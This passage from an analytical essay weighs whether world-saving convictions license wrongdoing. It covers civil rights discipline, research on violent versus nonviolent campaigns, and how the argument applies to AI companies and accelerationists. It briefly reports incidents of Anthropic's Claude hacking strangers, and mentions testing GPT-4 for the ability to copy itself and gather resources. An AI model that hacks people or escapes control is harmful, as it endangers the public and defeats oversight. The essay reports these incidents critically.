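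Civil rights organizers prepared volunteers for violence from others by having them practise how to respond. In Nashville, the minister James Lawson ran workshops where some volunteers played hostile white customers. They shouted insults at the other volunteers and shoved them, and those volunteers learned not to hit back. Students at the Nashville sit-ins followed written rules of conduct. Volunteers in Birmingham signed a pledge to refrain from violence "of fist, tongue, or heart", and organizers gave other work to people who could not keep it.

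The movement still excused some tactics that troubled its friends. In Birmingham its leaders let schoolchildren march, and the police met them with dogs and fire hoses. Attorney General Robert Kennedy and Malcolm X both objected to putting children in danger. The organizers replied that segregation was already harming those children. This is the kind of reasoning at issue in the moral-hazard argument, but it didn't lead the organizers to violence.

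Not everyone in the civil rights movement was strictly non-violent. Many activists kept guns at home for protection, and an armed group called the Deacons for Defense guarded civil rights workers in Louisiana. In 1959 the country's leading civil rights organization, the NAACP, suspended Robert Williams, a local branch president, for saying that Black people should meet violence with violence. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee later turned away from non-violence and in 1969 removed "Nonviolent" from its name. But King's organization kept its commitment to non-violence through years of arrests, beatings and murders.

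### Did the small wrongs cause the larger ones?

Repression, rivalry and isolation are the main competing explanations, and the four cases differ on all of them.

| | Repression | Rivalry | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Underground | Police violence and surveillance | Factions fighting for control of SDS | Closed collectives, then life in hiding |
| FTX | None | Ordinary business competition | A small circle living and working together |
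| Stop AI | Arrests for blockades | Disputes over tactics and message | One founder at odds with the group |
| Civil rights movement | Beatings, bombings, murders and wiretaps | Competition with more militant groups | Little, because of ties to churches and colleges |

Repression can't be the whole explanation, since the civil rights movement suffered the most repression and its main organizations stayed peaceful. In the Weather Underground's case, the call to fight in Chicago also came before Hampton's death, so Rudd could say that the killing confirmed the strategy. Rivalry is present in every political case, including the peaceful one. Isolation fits the pattern better. The Weather Underground and FTX's inner circle both cut themselves off from people who disagreed, while civil rights organizers had to answer to congregations, parents and local donors. But wrongdoing can also cause isolation,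 because people with something to hide avoid outsiders.

Personality matters too, especially when one member breaks away from a group that stays peaceful. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a type of lone attacker who is socially connected and unusually sympathetic to victims. Their example is Clayton Waagner, an abortion opponent who turned to terrorism after holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter. He seems to have been moved by one moment of grief rather than a series of small excuses.

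It is also hard to show that small wrongs cause large ones. Ruth's belief about the pandemic might lead her first to lie and later to use force, even if the lie did nothing to make the force easier. In that case, an ally who persuaded her to stop lying would remove a warning sign without reducing the danger. To show that the lie itself mattered, we would need to compare Ruth with someone equally convinced who never lied, and these histories offer no such comparison. They make it believable that small deceptions can lead to large ones, or brawls to bombings, but they give much less support to the claim that lies or peaceful lawbreaking can lead to violence.

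### Why violent movements alone would mislead

Almost every movement exaggerates or breaks a rule at some point, so almost every violent movement will have done so beforehand, whether or not small wrongs lead to violence. Suppose 900 of 1,000 movements excuse minor wrongs. Nine of the 900 turn violent, and so does one of the other 100. A historian who studied only the ten violent movements would find that nine had excused minor wrongs first, and might conclude that small wrongs lead to violence, even though the rate of violence is 1 per cent in both groups.

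Studies that compare violent and peaceful people with the same cause avoid this mistake, but they are rare. McCauley and Moskalenko describe one from 2010, in which Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 nonviolent Muslim radicals. Both groups distrusted their governments and hated Western foreign policy. The peaceful radicals were more likely to have jobs, to have studied at university and to have taken part in political protest. Someone who studied only the terrorists might have blamed their violence on this distrust and hatred, which the peaceful radicals shared. The samples are small, however, and protest may not have kept anyone peaceful, since people who dislike violence may be more likely to protest.

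The four histories here are famous because something dramatic happened, and three of them involve a serious wrong or an alleged one. So they can show how a slide might work, but we can't use them to estimate how often it happens.

### What groups that held the line have done

Groups that stay peaceful often decide in advance what they will not do. PauseAI US requires volunteers to sign an agreement to avoid violence and obey the law. It also checks the signs at its protests and rejects any with words or images, such as blood, that might suggest violence. Stop AI allows lawbreaking but forbids violence. PauseAI's rule is easier to apply because people argue less about what is illegal than about what is violent. But it would have prohibited the Nashville sit-ins. The civil rights movement shows that a group can break the law for years without sliding into violence if it sets another clear limit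 and trains people to keep to it.

A code does little unless someone enforces it against friends. City Journal, a critic of Stop AI, argued that the cause had given Kirchner a moral rationale for violence. But it credited the group with alerting the police, which a circle of supporters might not have done. The Weather Underground had no such check because its leaders chose violence themselves. FTX had none either, because the people who objected could not remove the founder.

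Outsiders can check a movement in ways its members can't. A court heard Kaufmyn's case, and reporters watched what civil rights marchers did. Morgan reports that Stop AI has taken advice from members of Extinction Rebellion, an environmental group, on how to look after its activists. Ruth could ask an accountant to control the campaign's money and a scientist to check its claims. They wouldn't need to share her fear of a pandemic, and it might help if they didn't.

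People also need something lawful to do. In their *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) recommend promoting non-violent activism and addressing grievances. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that peaceful organizing gives people "something other than violence to do", a view PauseAI shares. But members of such groups may be peaceful partly because peaceful people choose to join them. An activist who sees no progress from campaigning may also stop considering it a real alternative to violence.

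Expulsion protects a group's reputation more reliably than it protects the public. It can cut a distressed person off from the friends most likely to notice a change in him, and della Porta's research suggests that isolation makes militants worse. After PauseAI US forced out two members who wanted to break the law, the two started a more confrontational group. Stop AI says the man later accused of attacking Altman's home once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Banning talk of violence was reasonable, but a group that does so also needs someone to follow up with a person who asks that question.

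## Does violence advance the causes it is used for?

Consequentialists who defend violence and those who oppose it both rely on claims about whether it works. Ruth needs to know q, the chance that an attack would help rather than backfire, and so far she has only guessed. Political scientists have studied how often violence gets people what they want, but mostly in rebellions and riots, which have little in common with one woman attacking a laboratory.

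### Campaigns against governments

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a region. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

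Stephan and Chenoweth think nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones because more people will join them, and because a government that attacks unarmed crowds loses support at home and abroad. Among campaigns that faced violent repression, they estimate that nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed as violent ones. They also expected soldiers to be more likely to change sides when a campaign was nonviolent, but their statistical test didn't confirm this.

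The 53 per cent success rate for nonviolent campaigns is probably too high, because historians rarely record a peaceful campaign that the police crush in its first week. Stephan and Chenoweth call this omission their study's major limitation. If there were 50 such failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns in their data, the true success rate would be 35 per cent. But their main source on violent campaigns covers only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so they will also have missed many small armed groups that failed early.

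Critics also object to sorting campaigns into only two kinds, since many mostly peaceful movements include some rioting. Alexei Anisin added separate categories for unarmed violence, as well as cases from the nineteenth century and some that earlier researchers had left out. In his data, nonviolent campaigns succeeded 48 per cent of the time, campaigns with unarmed violence 61 per cent, and fully violent campaigns 30 per cent. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, treat his critique as a useful guide to both the strengths and weaknesses of civil resistance. His figures are the best evidence here for defending riots, but they don't support armed attacks.

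A deeper problem is that movements choose their methods. A popular movement can hold mass protests, while an unpopular one can't and may take up arms instead. Suppose that popular movements succeed 60 per cent of the time and unpopular ones 20 per cent, whatever methods they use. Suppose also that 80 of 100 popular movements choose nonviolence, but only 20 of 100 unpopular ones do.

| | Nonviolent | Violent |
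|---|---|---|
| Popular movements | 48 of 80 succeed | 12 of 20 succeed |
| Unpopular movements | 4 of 20 succeed | 16 of 80 succeed |
| All movements | 52 per cent succeed | 28 per cent succeed |

In that case, nonviolence would appear to almost double a movement's chances even if it had no effect on them. Stephan and Chenoweth allowed for how democratic each country was and whether foreign states helped either side, but a cause's popularity before its campaign began is much harder to measure. Researchers who re-ran the analysis found that some results were misreported and that others shifted with modest changes to the model. They concluded that the data don't clearly support the claim that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones, but stressed that this isn't evidence that nonviolence fails.

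Both nonviolent and violent campaigns have become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that nonviolent revolutions had succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent of the time since 2010. Violent revolutions had succeeded 8 per cent of the time since 2010. Chenoweth suggested that nonviolent success had declined partly because campaigns drew smaller crowds and relied too much on marches instead of strikes.

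In *Double Standards in Comparisons of Violence and Nonviolence*, Dobos restates the original figures as failure rates, about half for nonviolent movements and about three-quarters for those that used violence. This framing would help Ruth, who counts her own failed petitions but has no list of failed attacks.

None of these counts suggests that armed violence works better than nonviolence for a mass campaign, but they don't show how much of the difference in outcomes is due to the methods themselves.

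### Terrorism

Ruth has no mass movement, so the record of small militant groups is more relevant to her. In 2006 the political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organizations. They had 42 policy aims between them, such as expelling an occupying army or setting up an Islamic state. Stephan and Chenoweth report that the groups achieved only 7 per cent of these aims, or three of the 42.

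Abrahms's explanation is that people infer what a group wants from what it does. If a group kills civilians, the public concludes that it wants to destroy their society, and the government sees no point in offering concessions. If Ruth published a modest demand for safety inspections on the day of her attack, most people might still think she hates scientists.

Other scholars think terrorism often works, particularly in getting democracies to give up territory. Robert Pape studied 11 campaigns of suicide terrorism that ended between 1980 and 2001 and linked six to concessions. Only one of the six fully achieved the terrorists' goals. The others brought partial withdrawals, talks or the release of a leader from prison.

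Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Counting only fully achieved aims would leave out a group that wanted a whole province and got half of it, even though its supporters value the gain. But Abrahms counted partial successes too, so the disagreement also depends on which groups were studied. Pape's campaigns involved only a handful of countries, and a government may withdraw for reasons of its own. Abrahms's list is biased the other way because it consists of groups that the United States still considered a threat in 2001, which leaves out militants who had already won and entered government.

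### Riots and elections

Evidence from within one country avoids some of the problems of comparing revolutions. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. It compared counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election with similar counties that did not. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. In most of the models, violent protests lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

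Wasow also had to rule out that violence broke out in places that were already turning against the Democrats. To do this, he used rainfall after Martin Luther King's murder on 4 April 1968, when 137 protests turned violent. Rain keeps people indoors and falls regardless of local politics, so it made the location of riots partly random. He estimated that violent protests lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in counties that were at least 90 per cent white. Rain in the days before the murder, or later in April when there were few protests, made no clear difference to the vote.

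Richard Nixon narrowly won the 1968 presidential election on a promise of law and order. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the violent protests, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, won about 75 per cent of the simulations. This result assumes that the protests moved about two percentage points of the vote from Humphrey to Nixon in each affected county.

The main weakness of the rainfall method is that neighbouring counties share their weather, so thousands of counties in a single week amount to far fewer independent observations. *Do protests work?*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates Wasow's result on violent protest as medium quality and his result on nonviolent protest as low, because the second doesn't use the rainfall method. Wasow notes that more than 750 protests turned violent in the period he studied, and that a smaller number might have had a different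 effect or none.

Protests where the participants were violent received more and longer articles in *The New York Times*, placed closer to the front page, even after Wasow accounted for violence by the police. But the coverage tended to be about riots rather than civil rights. When protesters stayed peaceful and the police attacked them, the articles still mostly used the language of civil rights. An activist who judges an attack by the number of headlines could therefore think it succeeded when it had harmed her cause.

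The best evidence on the other side comes from Los Angeles. In April 1992 a jury acquitted four white police officers who had been filmed beating Rodney King, a Black man. The riot that followed killed 54 people and caused over a billion dollars in damage. About a month later, Californians voted on whether to fund public schools and universities, as they had in 1990. Wasow cites Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019), who compared the two votes across 1,676 precincts near the riot. They expected voters to connect school funding, but not university funding, with the needs of Black residents.

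Support for school funding rose 4.9 percentage points more than support for university funding. The difference was 7.3 points among Black voters and 2.8 among white voters, and it was larger closer to where the riot began. It was only 0.3 points across Los Angeles County as a whole, and near zero in other large Californian counties. The change seems to have come mainly from people who registered and voted because of the riot, since surveys found no change in Black residents' views on education spending.

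The design can't completely separate the effect of the riot from the effects of the beating and the trial, and it assumes that voters treat universities as unrelated to race. In addition, the vote was about schools, whereas the riot began over the police.

Both findings could be correct, because a riot might rally nearby people who share the rioters' grievance but drive away voters in distant states who see it only on television. Enos told Blei that people should be careful in drawing lessons from the 1960s, because racial attitudes have changed and the destruction then was far greater than in more recent unrest. Neither result is encouraging for Ruth, because few people feel about her cause as Black residents of Los Angeles felt about King's beating, and she needs support from people who are not yet worried about pandemics.

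The evidence for peaceful protest is stronger. *Do protests work?* reviews studies that apply the rainfall method to nonviolent events. Where it rained on the day of the conservative Tea Party protests in 2009, Republicans later won about one percentage point less of the vote. The researchers repeated the test with 627 other dates, and rain on almost none of them had as large an effect. Rain on the first Earth Day in 1970 predicted weaker support for environmental spending years later. The review's author is 90 per cent confident that protests work in some contexts, but discloses donating to PauseAI US and hoping that protests work.

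The sociologist Benjamin Case argues that riots can also strengthen a movement by making participants feel powerful. Brian Martin replies in *Towards strategic rioting?* that peaceful action can have the same effect. He also questions Case's comparison of American riots with peaceful demonstrations, because ordinary demonstrations in the United States may be too routine to count as nonviolent action the way Gandhi's campaigns do. Neither argument concerns a lone attacker, who has no fellow participants to inspire.

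### How outsiders react

Experiments can isolate the effect of tactics by describing the same cause with different kinds of protest. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 results from 4,598 people and found more support for nonviolent movements than for violent ones (d = 0.25). If we picked at random one person who had read about each kind of movement, the one who had read about the nonviolent movement would be more supportive about 57 per cent of the time.

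The 0.25 figure is the gap between nonviolent and violent protest, though people sometimes quote it as the benefit of nonviolent protest itself. Some of the experiments had a comparison group that read about neither. Compared with that group, reading about nonviolent protest raised people's willingness to help by 0.17, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and reading about violent protest changed it by −0.03, which is practically nothing. These experiments suggest that violence wins no support and that peaceful protest may win a little, but they don't show that violence backfires.

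Even the difference of 0.25 may be too large, because published studies found bigger effects than unpublished ones. Researchers may also be reluctant to publish a finding that violence works. The tactics compared in an experiment can also differ in more than violence. PsyPost's *Study on protesting finds non-violence better communicates the illegitimacy of a situation* describes an experiment on mining in which the violent protesters formed a blockade and threw things, while the peaceful ones collected signatures. Readers who learned about the peaceful protest were more likely to think the mining was wrong. The violent protest had no more effect than no protest, but we can't tell how a peaceful blockade would have done.

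People tolerate violence more when it is a last resort. Orazani, Wohl and Leidner ran four experiments for *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, with 447 to 466 participants each. Three were about invented movements in Bhutan or the United Kingdom, and one was about a real American movement. In the first three, participants were more willing to support violence if the movement had tried nonviolence and failed. Ruth could cite this, since two laboratories have ignored her petitions. But participants read that peaceful methods had failed, and they had no reason to doubt it, whereas the public could name many peaceful methods that Ruth hasn't tried.

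### Radical flanks

An attack that makes Ruth hated might still help people who share her cause. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank could help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole movement look dangerous.

In *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, a review of research on mass movements, Chenoweth (2023) found that organized armed violence, on balance, seems to reduce an otherwise nonviolent movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed violence are less clear. A summary from Harvard Kennedy School adds that experts may disagree partly because they use different methods. Armed struggle seems to do its harm indirectly, by reducing participation in peaceful campaigns that run alongside it. That appears to have happened in Burma in 1988 and in South Africa between 1952 and 1961.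 In South Africa's later campaign against apartheid, from 1983 to 1994, armed violence seems to have helped in some ways and hurt in others.

The best experimental evidence that an attack could help a cause comes from two experiments that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022. They covered the animal rights and climate movements and had 2,772 participants in all. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the experimenters varied whether another group in the movement had radical aims or used radical tactics such as destroying property. Radical tactics, but not radical aims, increased support for the moderate group, which seemed less extreme by comparison.

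The gain went to the moderates, not to the people using the tactics. Wasow cites earlier experiments, two of them by the same researchers, in which extreme tactics reduced support for the movement that used them because people identified with it less. The benefit therefore depends on the public seeing the two groups as separate. Researchers can ensure this in an experiment by describing the groups separately, but after the attack on Altman's home, some commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist because he had posted on its forum.

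Many radical flanks aren't violent, either. Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest, says in an article in Waging Nonviolence that a radical flank's shocking tactics can raise support for moderate groups. Its best-known example is Just Stop Oil, whose members blocked a British motorway in 2022 without attacking anyone. If shock is what helps the moderates, Ruth could shock people without violence, for example by chaining herself to the laboratory's gate.

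### One attacker and a global cause

Most of the ways that force can succeed require many people. A mass campaign can stop a city from working and persuade soldiers to disobey, and a guerrilla army can hold territory. Ruth can damage a building or hurt someone, but then she depends on other people responding as she hopes. The research on terrorism is the closest match to her case, but the groups studied usually had many members and could offer to stop attacking in exchange for concessions. Ruth could not make that offer from prison after a single attack.

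Partial success is also worth less to her cause. A separatist group that wins one valley has gained part of what it wants, but closing one laboratory or stopping one AI company achieves little if the same work continues elsewhere.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay on LessWrong, lists more than a dozen ways violence against AI developers could increase the danger from AI. For example, frightened executives might rush to deploy their systems. Companies might cancel outside audits and treat worried employees as security threats, and China might refuse to deal with anyone connected to the movement. These effects are plausible, but the essay gives no data on how likely they are. It also omits the strongest argument for violence, because its author feared readers would mistake that argument for an endorsement. One commenter objected that a separate violent faction might not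 discredit the moderates, and thought radical environmentalists had done little harm to mainstream climate activism.

Success rates can't settle the value of q either, because they don't distinguish attacks that fail from attacks that backfire. Suppose 7 of 100 attacks achieve their aim. If the other 93 change nothing, the attacks help the cause on average, apart from the direct harm they do. If 50 of the 93 make things worse, the attacks probably hurt the cause. Abrahms's figure is compatible with both cases. Wasow's study is more useful because it measures harm to a cause as well as failure to help it, but its data are votes after a week of riots in more than a hundred places.

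The effect of an attack in Ruth's calculation, a one-in-a-million change in the risk of a pandemic, is also far too small for any study to detect. If she succeeded, there would be no pandemic, and nobody could tell whether she had prevented one or none had been coming. No dataset covers attempts to avert a worldwide catastrophe, so she can't look up how often violence has worked for a cause like hers.

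The evidence on Ruth's peaceful options has the same gap. The 53 per cent success rate comes from campaigns against governments, so it is little evidence of whether a petition will make a laboratory safer. But she can compare the two methods without knowing exactly how well either works. The evidence on armed violence ranges from no clear benefit to substantial harm, apart from disputed concessions to terrorists and a possible gain for moderates, while the evidence on peaceful protest ranges from no clear benefit to modest gains. Ruth would need a specific reason to think her attack would be an exception, and she would have to be able to defend it to somebody who didn't already agree with her.

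## Does the argument apply equally to the movement's opponents?

The director of the laboratory may also believe his work will save the world. Suppose he thinks his research will lead to a vaccine that saves a billion people. A journalist asks how many accidents the laboratory has had, and he says two when the number is five. The lie bothers him a little until he compares it with a billion deaths. He has reasoned exactly as Ruth did, and the four steps of the moral-hazard argument apply to both of them, whichever one is right about the research.

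Ruth and this director each think their victory will save the world. They can't both be right, and better evidence about the research might settle the matter. A different director might agree with Ruth that such research could start a pandemic, but think his careful laboratory should do it before a careless one does. He and Ruth would disagree only about the remedy. People who argue about AI disagree in both ways.

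### Accelerationists and worried builders

Accelerationists want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Mowshowitz writes that some of them have threatened or called for violence against AI's opponents, reasoning that AI can cure disease, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, said that an investor had called for violence against him.

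The arithmetic behind such threats is as simple as Ruth's. Suppose that sufficiently advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. An hour's delay would then mean about 1,100 more deaths, so killing one effective campaigner might seem justified. Like Ruth's, this calculation leaves out that other people would take over the campaigner's work, and that the public might turn against AI and delay the cures further.

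Some company leaders share the activists' fear of extinction and build AI anyway. Häggström notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent in 2023. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that people who build these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment work, agreed with Coxon and put his own estimate above 10 per cent within ten years.

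They continue partly because they believe the technology will be safer in their hands. Häggström traces this belief through the companies' histories. The founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, wanted to create superintelligence to benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have judged its rivals correctly, but the result was four companies in the race instead of one.

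Amodei also shares the accelerationists' hopes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicts AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks not building AI would deprive people of these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless.

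### Why the hazard should be symmetrical

If believing that they are saving the world corrupts activists, it should also corrupt founders, investors and officials who believe the same of themselves. The analyst Ben Thompson argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. This resembles moral licensing, for which the experimental evidence is weak, but the moral-hazard argument supports a similar conclusion without it. A founder who thinks that humanity's survival depends on his company's lead will think almost anything that protects the lead is worth the harm it causes.

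An official who thinks his country must win the AI race faces the same temptation, and he may be able to use the police. Mowshowitz criticizes a senior White House official for treating discussion of the logical consequences of superintelligence as incitement to violence. He also criticizes other people for wanting the government to arrest AI's critics.

Company leaders make a similar criticism of activists. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei complains that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became prominent in 2023 and 2024. He says they thought about the subject in a quasi-religious way and called for extreme actions without evidence to justify them. That may be fair, but building a machine that one thinks might kill everyone is also an extreme action and needs at least as much evidence.

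### Promises and candour

Anthropic's pledge to pause is the clearest case of a company abandoning a commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped this commitment in February 2026.

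Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had also been slow to act, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. The company argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word.

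Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would make the world less safe, but this reason has the same flaw as Ruth's comparison with a billion deaths. A company in a race can always say that keeping a burdensome promise would help its less careful rivals, so it can't use this reason to decide which promises to keep. In its favour, Anthropic announced and explained the change, and promised public safety goals, a report on risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, outside review. Ruth offered nothing like this when she forged the memo.

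Other complaints concern candour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of charges by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One is that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents of its AI, Claude, hacking strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. The company later walked this back. Calvin also objected to a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress because it would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei replied that the company could have handled both better.

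Nate Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, accuses Amodei of playing down the danger. Soares writes that when a television interviewer asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and then said the chance of things going wrong was not all that high. If Soares is right, Amodei erred in the opposite direction from Ruth, who exaggerated her support. But Amodei may have lowered his estimate since 2023, or may not regard 10 per cent as very high.

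OpenAI's critics point to its lobbying. Platformer reports that OpenAI opposed a California bill on safety standards and sought to weaken the European Union's AI law. OpenAI also had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a nonprofit advocate who supported another California bill, as part of an inquiry into whether Elon Musk was directing or influencing such groups. It later backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for some serious harms if it published safety reports and had not caused the harms recklessly or intentionally. Ordinary companies also lobby and send subpoenas without believing that they are saving the world, so these examples don't show that this belief caused OpenAI's conduct.

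### Imposing a risk on everyone

The most serious charge against AI companies is that they risk other people's lives without asking. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift, and asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström writes that Altman, unlike the driver, has asked few if any of the 8 billion people whose lives he might put at risk with a new model.

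Consent is hard to apply on this scale. If each person could veto any project that put her at risk, nobody could build an airport. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is inappropriate to call anything less than such a veto "informed consent", because people would have no way to opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and thinks slower progress would allow more time for public debate. Anthropic has nevertheless built its models without waiting for such an election.

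Governments have taken similar risks. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but in their report they called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI reported that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that the risks needed more research.

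Companies answer that the danger won't disappear if they stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Suppose the risk of extinction would be 20 per cent if a careful company stayed out of the race. If the company joined and its rivals copied its safeguards, the risk might fall to 18 per cent, saving 160 million lives in expectation. If it sped up the race instead, the risk might rise to 22 per cent, adding 160 million expected deaths.

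Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. So the case for building AI depends on a number like Ruth's q, and the people estimating it have staked their careers on the answer. Even if they are right, lowering a risk doesn't remove the need for consent, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the operation would help her.

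Häggström also warns against treating an explanation as an excuse. "If we don't do it, someone else will" may explain why a company builds AI, but when every company under commercial pressure reasons this way, the result can be an outcome none of them wanted.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. They urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

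*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The signatories include Soares, Elmore of PauseAI US and Jeff McMahan, the philosopher of defensive force, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, said they disagree about almost everything but all see a threat in a company that believes "its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). This applies the moral-hazard argument to a company instead of a protest movement.

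Such a broad coalition shows that people with opposed views distrust Anthropic, but their reasons may differ. An accelerationist could sign because he thinks the company wants too much regulation, while the Center accuses it of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The word "quietly" is also unfair if it refers to the change in February, because Anthropic published its reasons that day.

Amodei's second essay, published twelve days after the statement, sets out his reasons for continuing. He thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He says his "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and putting pressure on rivals to copy them, not rushing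 to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic.

The essay proposes laws that would require outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit how fast AI may improve itself. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Its shares jumped on the news, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The jump makes the pause weaker evidence of sacrifice, but it also roughly fits Amodei's strategy, since he wants caution to be profitable.

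In his earlier reply to Calvin, Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost the company a great deal, including strict filters against biological misuse, delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic's concern is sincere, but they don't rebut the charge in the statement, because the moral-hazard argument is about sincere people.

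Soares says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your rivals, but he is certain that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. This standard is useful because outsiders can partly check whether a company meets it. Proposing strict laws helps Anthropic meet the standard, though proposing a bill that overrides stronger state laws would count against the company.

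### Differences between activists and companies

Building AI is legal and attacking an AI company is not. This difference favours the companies, because lawful conduct is more predictable than private violence. But the same standard applies to anyone's methods, so it counts against an accelerationist who threatens a critic and in favour of a campaigner who collects signatures. Legality is also a weaker defence for a company that helped to write the law.

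An attacker usually intends to harm someone, while a company only exposes people to a risk. Many people think intended harm is harder to justify, which also favours the companies. However, an activist who damages a building and hopes that nobody is inside doesn't intend to injure anyone either. The number of people at risk also matters, since even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, far more than a lone attacker is likely to cause.

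Companies have much more power, which counts against them. In the earlier examples, Ruth's attack would change the expected number of deaths by 8,000, and the company's decision to join the race would change it by 160 million, so the same overconfidence would do 20,000 times as much damage in the company. Developers can reply that they also know more, because they work with the models every day. But insiders disagree among themselves. Joe Benton argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that the industry will soon expose people to more danger than ever, and that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

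Money also counts against the companies. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Someone who stands to gain that much has a second reason to believe the world needs his product. Activists can gain donations and admiration from their cause, but seldom a fortune. Extinction would kill the builders too, but almost all of the 8 billion people who share that risk would get no such fortune if things went well.

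Companies are more accountable than a secret attacker, because courts can fine them, reporters can investigate them and employees can resign in protest. This favours companies over violent activists, but not over a group such as PauseAI, which also acts in public. But no court could hold anyone responsible after an extinction, and AI companies set up some of the checks on themselves. Under its new policy, for instance, Anthropic appoints the experts who review its risk reports. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

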